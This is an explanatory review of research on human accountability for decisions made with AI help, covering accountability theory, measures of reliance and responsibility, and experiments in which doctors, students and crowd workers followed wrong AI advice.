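# Accountability for Decisions Made with AI: What Studies Find About Overreliance, Checking, Stopping Use and Explaining to Others

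## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision made with AI?

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help make a decision usually remain answerable for it. For example, a hospital doctor is starting a patient on a new drug, and a program processes the patient's record and recommends 10 milligrams a day. The doctor prescribes 6 because that morning's blood test, which is not yet in the record, shows that the patient's kidneys are clearing drugs slowly. The patient saw the 10 on the screen and wants to know why the doctor chose a lower dose.

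The 10 milligrams on the screen is an AI output, a term that also covers scores, drafts and answers to questions. The prescription for 6 is the decision, and the doctor, as the user of the system, made it. The outcome is the drug's effect on the patient. Each of these can go wrong without the others. The program can recommend a bad dose that does no harm because the doctor rejects it. The doctor can make a good decision given everything anyone could have known at the time, and the patient can still react badly. The patient can also do fine on a dose that nobody should have prescribed, and then probably nobody will ask about it. A loan officer with a credit score and a judge with a risk score are in much the same position.

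### Answering to someone

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did. The forum, which can be one person or a body such as a court, can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens's last condition is met if consequences could follow, whether or not they do. Without that possibility, the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums approve or reward, and because ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish but still get people redress. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A hospital could publish every AI output and every prescription, but its doctors would not be accountable in this sense until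 a particular person or body could ask one of them about a particular dose.

A doctor answers to several forums, each with different questions. A court asks whether she followed the law, and a disciplinary tribunal of other doctors asks whether she met professional standards. The patient asks why the number changed, and is the least certain of the three as a forum. Bovens doubts that clients always count as a full forum, because they often have no way to pass judgement or impose consequences. But the consequences can come from a different forum, such as a tribunal to which the patient can complain.

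Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the same relation to AI systems themselves and concluded that it too often fails at every step, because people cannot question the system, argue with it or sanction it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, point out that AI systems cannot be the actor in this relation because they lack legal personhood. For auditing, the paper treats the reasons a model generates as a kind of account, but it explicitly says that this is a method, not a claim that the model is culpable.

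So the account has to come from people, who may include the doctor, whoever built the program, whoever at the hospital bought it, and whoever decided which records it could draw on. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with it by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to what they contributed. Disciplinary tribunals for doctors take the last approach. They try to establish how far the doctor's own performance met professional standards, and a doctor who says "the program recommended it" has answered only part of that question.

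Accountability differs from responsibility and liability. Responsibility means having the task of making the decision and a share in causing its outcome. Felt responsibility is a user's own sense of that share, which may be larger or smaller than the actual share. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not yet distinguish it from "responsibility".

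In practice, responsibility, accountability and liability often fall on different people. A doctor alone on a night shift is responsible for the dose even if nobody ever asks her about it. The head of her department may have to account for a prescription despite having had no part in it. If the patient sues, the hospital may be liable, since most Western countries accept that an organisation can bear liability in its own name. The doctor would then pay nothing but still have to face the tribunal.

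### What the expectation of questions does to people

Psychologists start with what the person making the decision thinks. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research up to then, treats accountability as an expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify one's thoughts, feelings or actions to others. This expectation can differ from the relation Bovens describes. For example, a doctor who is answerable to a tribunal may behave as though she were not if she works on a ward where nobody reviews prescriptions.

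Lerner and Tetlock asked when this expectation reduces errors of judgement, when it has no effect on them and when it makes them worse. Tetlock's social contingency model assumes that people want to keep their standing with those who judge them and would rather not think harder than they must. What they do therefore depends on which defensible position takes the least effort. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) worked out the model's predictions.

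When people know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, the easiest thing to do is agree with the audience. Tetlock and colleagues call this the acceptability heuristic. Suppose everyone on a ward knows that the consultant who reviews prescriptions thinks the program does better than junior doctors. A junior doctor can then accept the program's dose of 10 milligrams without thinking it through. If the consultant is known to distrust the program, the junior doctor can choose a different dose with just as little thought.

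If the doctor doesn't know the consultant's views, she can't take the shortcut of matching them. She needs a dose she can defend against any objection, so she considers how someone might criticise her for ignoring the recommendation, or for following it after seeing that blood test. This is called pre-emptive self-criticism, and the theory gives reason to hope that it leads to a better decision.

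A doctor who learns only after choosing a dose that she must justify it will put most of her effort into finding reasons why it was right, because changing her mind would look like admitting a mistake. This is called defensive bolstering.

The 1989 experiment tested these predictions on 325 people and four political questions: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The experimenters promised some participants anonymity. They told the others to expect to defend their opinions in conversation with another participant. They described this person as liberal to some, as conservative to others, and gave the rest no description. Some people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and some afterwards. The researchers scored these written thoughts on whether the writer saw more than one side of the question and connected the sides.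 The results supported all three predictions.

None of those four questions has an agreed right answer, though, so the experiment shows that people considered more sides of an issue, but not whether they decided better. (Earlier experiments by Tetlock did find less overconfidence, among other improvements, in people who expected to justify their views.) Every accountable participant also knew about the conversation before taking a position. The experiment varied whether they had committed themselves by the time they wrote, so it did not test the effect of a surprise demand for reasons. *Accountable for What?*, a study of public-sector decisions, predicts that people who learn only afterwards that they must justify a decision will look for arguments in its favour. It then sets that case aside for civil servants because they should expect questions at any time. Doctors should too, although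 a vague awareness that somebody might ask one day probably has a weaker effect than a scheduled review.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. They do so only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect their audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they said or did earlier. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, is more favourable and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions. But most of that research took place in laboratories with students, where it is easy to provide an audience whose views are unknown, and this is mostly not possible in a hospital department. *Accountable for What?* tested the theory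 in public administration by comparing detailed rules, which show decision-makers what the people they answer to want, with loose standards, which do not. Its two experiments found no clear support for the theory, only a tentative sign that people put more effort into the decision under loose standards.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Audiences also differ in what they ask about. Under process accountability, the doctor answers for how she decided on the dose, including which tests she read and whether she compared the recommendation with anything else. Outcome accountability means she answers for how the patient did.

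Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, collected the reasons why psychologists expect people to think more carefully when they must justify how they made a decision rather than how it turned out. A doctor who knows that a sound method will protect her is free to think, whereas fear of a bad result may make her thinking rigid. She also learns more about what to attend to from questions about her method than from an instruction to be right. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, add that judging people on results they cannot control can encourage them to protect themselves, either by going along with the consensus or by sticking to a judgment that is already proving wrong.

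The case for outcome accountability is that procedures become formalities over time. A hospital might require its doctors to open the AI's recommendation, tick a box to confirm that they considered it, and type a line of justification. A doctor can do all of that without thinking about the dose. Someone who has to answer for results at least has a reason to look for a better method than the official routine.

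Laboratory studies have tended to favour process accountability, but Patil and colleagues doubt that the comparison was fair. Participants who had to answer for outcomes often knew the standard in advance, while those who had to justify their process usually did not know which procedures the evaluator liked, and that uncertainty should produce self-criticism on its own. The process groups also often got a face-to-face interview, which may have made them feel taken seriously. In a workplace with a well-known approved procedure, both advantages could disappear, and process accountability could turn into plain conformity. For example, if the approved procedure on a ward is to follow the program, a doctor who expects questions about her process has good reason to do so.

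The effect of process accountability may also depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reported three studies in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on fairly simple tasks, but not on complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) compared process accountability with no accountability. In its first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate the toxicity of bugs shown in drawings, and one group had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgements well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. Explaining changed neither their accuracy nor how they approached the task. A second experiment, with a simpler rule for toxicity, had the same result. Only confidence changed, falling on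 the trials where people had to explain themselves. These findings are compatible with the 2011 ones if outcome accountability does some harm on simple tasks and process accountability has little effect.

Tetlock and Mellers argue that some errors are unavoidable when the evidence is ambiguous, and that pressure to account for them may only change which errors people make. A doctor who expects blame for overdoses can prescribe less to everyone. She will cause fewer overdoses but leave more patients undertreated, and she will be no better at telling which patient needs which dose. Similarly, a doctor who expects blame for departing from an AI program's advice can depart from it less often, whether it is right or wrong. Her rate of agreement with the program would rise a good deal, possibly without any change in her judgement.

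### What a user can do with an output

The doctor's options come down to five, and some of them combine.

- She can accept the output, so that it becomes the decision.
- She can check it before acting, by comparing it with independent information such as the morning's blood test. Researchers call this verification.
- She can override it, which means deciding against it for this patient while continuing to use the program for others.
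- She can stop using the program and no longer consult it at all.
- She can pass its reasons on. Many systems display reasons for an output, and those reasons are the explanation. What the doctor tells the patient is her rationale. She can build it from her own judgement or repeat what was on the screen.

Users rely on an AI system when they act on its output, whether or not they say they trust it. Overreliance is following a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one when the user's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which is hard for someone who consulted the system because they were unsure.

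Automation bias is using an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other information. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, describe it as thoughtless acceptance of what a system recommends. They argue that passive approval falls short of the human oversight that European rules on automated decisions call for, because the person has to assess and verify the recommendation. Automation bias is a way of deciding, so a doctor who looks only at the screen shows it even when the screen is right. Overreliance is a mistake, which the doctor makes only when the screen is wrong.

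The doctor who prescribed 6 milligrams did look elsewhere, and she overrode the program's recommendation of 10. She avoided overreliance if 10 was too much, but if 10 was right and 6 was too little, this was underreliance, however good her reasons sounded to the patient. On a ward, nobody may ever find out which it was, because the patient takes only one of the two doses. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using cases whose right answer they already know.

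## How do studies measure reliance and responsibility?

An experimenter who knows the right answer to a case can tell whether a participant who agreed with the AI was wrong, but not whether the AI influenced the participant's answer. Suppose the right dose was 6 milligrams, but the program recommended 10 and the doctor prescribed 10. She may have planned to prescribe 6 until she saw the recommendation, or she may have been about to prescribe 10 anyway. Most experiments on appropriate reliance address this by asking participants for each answer twice, before and after seeing the AI's recommendation.

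### Asking twice

In the two-stage design, the user answers alone, sees the AI output and then answers again. Psychologists had already used it to study advice between people, with one person as the judge and another as the advisor. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran a typical version online, in which 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants marked each review as genuine or fake and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction, kept or changed their answer, and rated their confidence again. After two practice reviews, they did this 16 times without learning which of their answers were right. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) gave almost the same task to 302 people and also withheld the results, to keep trust in the AI constant across reviews.

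The first answer shows roughly what the user would have done without the AI. (Only roughly, because a second look at the review might change some minds by itself.)

Other experiments show the case and the AI output together and ask for a single answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this the concurrent design. They prefer it partly because in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's output. A doctor, for example, may see the recommended dose as soon as she opens the patient's record. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people who have already given an answer may anchor on it. An image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, which they reanalysed, gives some support to this concern. People who first answered alone followed the AI less often, and classified fewer images correctly, than people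 who saw its output immediately. So the two-stage design probably changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

When a study records only the answer people give after seeing the AI's output, researchers can count how often people followed right and wrong outputs, but not how often the output changed their answer. This limits what the study can show about accountability. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether someone gave up a correct answer because of the AI or would have been wrong anyway.

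### How far an answer moves

For yes-or-no questions, the simplest measure is the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the user changes to the AI's answer. Some studies report an agreement rate, which is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The agreement rate is usually much higher because it includes cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start.

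For answers that are numbers, researchers use weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI output − first answer)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 units, the AI forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 40 units between her first estimate and the AI's forecast, so the weight is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it.

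The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the AI output, because the denominator is zero. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to treat such cases as missing in their trial on demand forecasting, registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. A small gap between the first answer and the AI output can also inflate the value. If the manager starts at 138, sees 140 and ends on 141, her weight on advice is 1.5, though she changed her forecast by only 3. Dharanikota and Ilango are considering limiting the values to between 0 and 1, or leaving out the extreme ones.

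A high weight can make a forecast less accurate. If the shop sells 120 units, the manager should have adjusted her forecast only halfway, a weight of 0.5, and if it sells 90, she should have kept her original forecast. The trial therefore also records how far each forecast was from true demand.

### A worked example

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether the user or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

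Imagine a user who answers 100 yes-or-no questions and always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it.

| User's first answer | AI output | Cases | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 74 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, also 0.6. She would have been right in 60 cases alone, and the AI alone would have been right in 80. With its help she is right in 74. She at first disagreed with the AI in 40 cases and switched in 22 of them (18 times correctly and 4 times incorrectly), so her switch rate is 55%. Her agreement rate is 82%.

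The ratios leave out the 60 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these because such cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI or on herself, but other researchers include them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares three schemes for classifying reliance, which often use different names for the same behaviour. If the user and the AI are both wrong and she keeps her answer, this is overreliance under the traditional scheme, but Schemmer and colleagues don't count it.

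The over-reliance rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The AI was wrong in 20 of the 100 cases and the user ended up with its wrong answer in 14, so on the traditional count she over-relied 70% of the time. If we count only the 10 of those cases in which she was right at first, she gave up her answer in 4, or 40%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists a formula that divides those 4 cases by all 40 in which she and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 10%. Research on alarms and other monitoring systems often divides errors instead into omission errors (missing a problem because the system did not flag it) and commission errors (following a wrong instruction despite better evidence).

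### Why accuracy is a poor guide to reliance

The user in the table would have been more accurate if she had followed the AI every time. She would have scored 80%, with a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, but she would never have caught any of the AI's mistakes.

People who rely on the AI in very different ways can also reach the same 74%. One person might accept 24 of the AI's 30 corrections but also give up all 10 right answers that the AI disputes. Another might keep all 10 right answers but accept only 14 of the 30 corrections. A hospital would want to train the first person to rely on the AI less and the second to rely on it more, but it couldn't tell them apart by their accuracy scores.

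A user whose two ratios are equal would need both to be above 0.75 to do better than the AI in this example. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results like that, in which the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. This definition is stricter than the usual one, and it makes appropriate reliance depend on how good the AI is. Our user would have met this definition with the same ratios if the AI had been slightly worse.

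Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the concurrent design, using an example in which the AI is right in seven of ten decisions and the person follows it in seven. If the person follows the seven right outputs and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. Each time the person follows a wrong output instead of a right one, two more decisions go wrong, so accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% with the same amount of reliance.

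Luck also affects results in small experiments. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases, someone who picks at random which seven outputs to follow has an 18.3% chance of beating it. But a user who overrides a very accurate AI too often cannot beat it. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the user overrides it in more than 20, at most 10 of those overrides can be corrections, so more than 10 must be new mistakes.

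Accuracy still matters, and a patient would presumably prefer the 80%. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the person using the AI contributed anything. To find that out, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

In the hotel-review study, for example, participants who saw only the AI's prediction had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%. This means they switched to right outputs about 30% of the time and to wrong ones about 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but because participants switched about equally often in both cases, it looks more like a general reluctance to switch. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the prediction, switched to right outputs 39% of the time and to wrong ones 31% of the time.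 They may have been a little better at telling the two apart, although the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant. Final accuracy was 54% in one group and 56% in the other, and that difference was not significant.

In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, no detectable change. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore cautions against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

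### Recording whether people check

All these measures are based on people's answers, and none shows how people reached them. To detect automation bias, researchers have to record what people do between seeing the AI's output and deciding.

Checking is fairly easy to measure in an experiment on a computer, because the software can log clicks, the time before the final answer and the documents a participant opened. The opened documents come closest to showing that the participant checked. If a blood test is behind a link, for example, a doctor who never clicks on it cannot have checked the recommended dose against it. A doctor who does click may still not have read the test. To get a better idea, the experimenter can make the test contradict the recommendation in some cases and see whether the doctor changes the dose.

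*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded use of the AI's explanations separately from use of the underlying evidence. People who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. Counting both as "engagement" would hide this difference. Reading the AI's explanations is also a weaker check than reading the evidence, because the explanations come from the same source as the output.

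Time is harder to interpret, because a slow answer can mean careful reading, indecision or distraction, and an experienced doctor may need only a few seconds to see that a dose is wrong. In Haduong and Smith's study, participants took about 30 seconds per review whether or not a wrong answer cost them money, although the researchers had expected them to be slower and more careful when they had money to lose. When their bonus depended on answering within 30 seconds, participants took about 20 and did slightly worse, which the researchers put down to rushing.

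### Measuring responsibility

Most studies of responsibility ask people for a rating. They may ask users how responsible they feel, or ask outsiders how responsible the user is. For example, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked participants how responsible a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer each were for an accident, from 0 ("totally not") to 100 ("totally"). The three ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could hold all three fully responsible, or none of them.

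Questions meant to measure how responsible people feel sometimes ask how much they contributed, and someone could feel she contributed little and still feel terrible about the result. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had people sort items into intact and defective ones with help from a classification system, then rate several statements from 1 to 7. To assess participants' sense of their own responsibility, the study asked whether they had used the system's indications, had relied on these more than on their own abilities, and could have done as well without the system. The only statement containing the word "responsible" was about people in general who use such a system.

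Douer and Meyer also have a way of measuring responsibility that doesn't depend on what anyone feels. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from the idea that if you can predict everything a person does from the system's output, the person adds nothing of her own. For a user who chooses between actions after seeing a classification, the measure is

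responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the user's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is Shannon's entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is always the same has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the user's action that remains once we know the system's output. The ratio is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the output does not account for.

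Take a loan officer with 100 applications. The AI recommends approving 50 and rejecting 50, and she follows it in 45 of each. She ends up approving 50 and rejecting 50, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that she does the same and a 10% chance that she doesn't, which leaves

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her comparative share is 0.47. It would be 0 if she had followed every recommendation, and 1 if her decisions had been unrelated to the recommendations.

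The measure has some odd consequences. An officer who tosses a coin for every application gets a 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends gets a 0, because her decisions are perfectly predictable from its recommendations. If an officer never looks at the screen, but she and the AI are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 90% of applications. With equal numbers of good and bad applications, her share is about 0.45, although the AI had no influence on her. Douer and Meyer call their quantity the person's *unique* contribution, so whatever the person and the system would both have got right counts towards the system.

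Douer and Meyer use the formula to calculate either the share that an ideally rational user would have, given how well she and the system each distinguish between the two kinds of case, or the share that people had in practice, based on what they did. In their experiments, the theoretical values correlated strongly with both the measured values and the ratings. In one theoretical example, a person has the final word on every decision, but the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling the cases apart, so her share is below 20%. She may still have to account for all of the decisions, and Douer and Meyer warn that a person in this position can face legal liability, and blame herself, for outcomes to which she contributed very little.

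The calculation assumes that the user and the system behave consistently, which is doubtful when the user is still learning how good the system is. It also averages over many cases, whereas a tribunal usually asks about one. An older model, which Douer and Meyer discuss but set aside for their purposes, deals with single events. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made her own action decisive. For example, a panel of three might decide on a loan by majority vote, and all three approve it. One colleague would have to switch sides to make any other member's vote decisive, so each member's responsibility is 1/2.

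### Who takes part, and in what

Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 are probably among the better studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty of them used the two-stage design at least in part.

In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online for small tasks. Schemmer and colleagues paid theirs 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each right answer. Such participants are suitable for studying hotel reviews, which anyone might read before booking a room. They are a less convincing model of doctors or judges, who have years of training and may have to defend their decisions afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found that 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to the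 participants' expertise.

Seven of the 22 studies used simulated AI, meaning no working system produced the outputs. This lets researchers decide exactly when the "AI" makes mistakes, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

Using a real system doesn't entirely remove the problem. The program that classified the hotel reviews was right about 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them. They had a good reason, since an ordinary sample of 16 reviews would have contained only about two wrong outputs. Even with eight, each participant's two ratios are based on roughly four cases each. But the selection made the program much less accurate for participants than it normally is, so their final accuracy is weak evidence of how well people would do with it in practice.

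Some studies measure trust and call it reliance, although either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust her bank advisor but decides that following the advice is still her best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what people did. The ratings also don't show whether the outputs people followed were right. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them.

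Most of these measures also require a case with one right answer, and usually a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's answer. But a chatbot's draft of a letter to a patient can be good apart from one wrong dose, and the doctor can keep half of it and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure reliance on such outputs.

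## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments, people followed from about a sixth to four-fifths of the wrong AI outputs they saw. Some of that range reflects real differences between users and tasks, and the rest comes from how researchers produced the wrong outputs and what they counted as following one.

### A flight simulator with a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, described an experiment that many later ones resemble. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and showed which buttons to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the map and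 gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for six others, so it was 94% reliable in each respect.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them, so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

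Yet the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving their overall score once it was wrong about one time in five, assuming that students kept relying on it to the same degree.

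The students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, well below the true figure. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students answered the question after the task.

Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka ran a second experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as co-pilot and helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no detectable effect, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must check each one. Students who were told about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. With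 96 crews spread over twelve combinations of conditions, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit from the second person or the "Verify" prompt.

### Doctors and planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who have more expertise and more reason to care about the task than students watching a gauge for course credit. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that they believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

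Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience greatly improved accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Even so, the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. These figures compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the reading, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than radiologists would encounter with systems in clinical use.

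In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice either from an AI system or, supposedly, from a human expert. It harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so the harm may not depend on the advice coming from AI.

A system's failure to flag a problem can mislead radiologists, as it misled the students in the simulator. Ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was very small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors, but the effect was in the same direction as in Skitka's study.

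More recent trials have used language models, which give doctors a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

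Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those given the faulty set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 14-point average gap probably understates the effect of the faulty recommendations. Three of the six cases were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three altered cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average includes doctors who never saw the errors. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

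It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty set was worse than no advice at all. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to that comparison. Less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's list of possible diagnoses, but much of that improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased. Specialists did no better with the lists.

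*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, repeated the three-in-six design with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, but this time all the doctors faced the errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other models rated its answer. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The result suggests that doctors in the earlier trial followed some of the wrong advice because they didn't know which cases to doubt. The traffic light only helps if the three other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

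### Errors the AI made by itself

Because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, other studies leave the system's own errors in place.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, which the doctor could see in 140 consultations but not in the other 120. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where it was hidden.

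Most of what looks like overreliance in this study may be coincidence, because the cases were hard and an illness that misleads a language model can lead a doctor to the same wrong diagnosis. The adjusted difference between visible and hidden suggestions was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with either no effect or a very large one. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%), but they did slightly worse with it in the easiest quarter of cases. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

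Hidden outputs are cheap to record, but few of the other studies here have any such check on coincidence.

The form of the advice also seems to affect how often people follow it when it is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and did not edit GPT-4's output. When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. The rate was similar when the model explained its reasoning step by step. When it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, the radiologists' diagnosis matched the first in 63% to 80% of cases.

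This result is surprising because a list of alternatives should encourage a second thought. It may partly be due to chance differences in the cases. GPT-4 got five of the 20 cases wrong when it gave a single diagnosis and seven wrong when it gave a list, so the two percentages are based on a few cases that were not all the same. Overall, radiologists with the list were no more accurate than radiologists without AI.

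Wrong advice did much less damage in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In 1,300 readings, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the right answer, so wrong advice can't explain those changes. In the other 13, or 1% of all readings, clinicians gave up a right diagnosis after the AI contradicted it.

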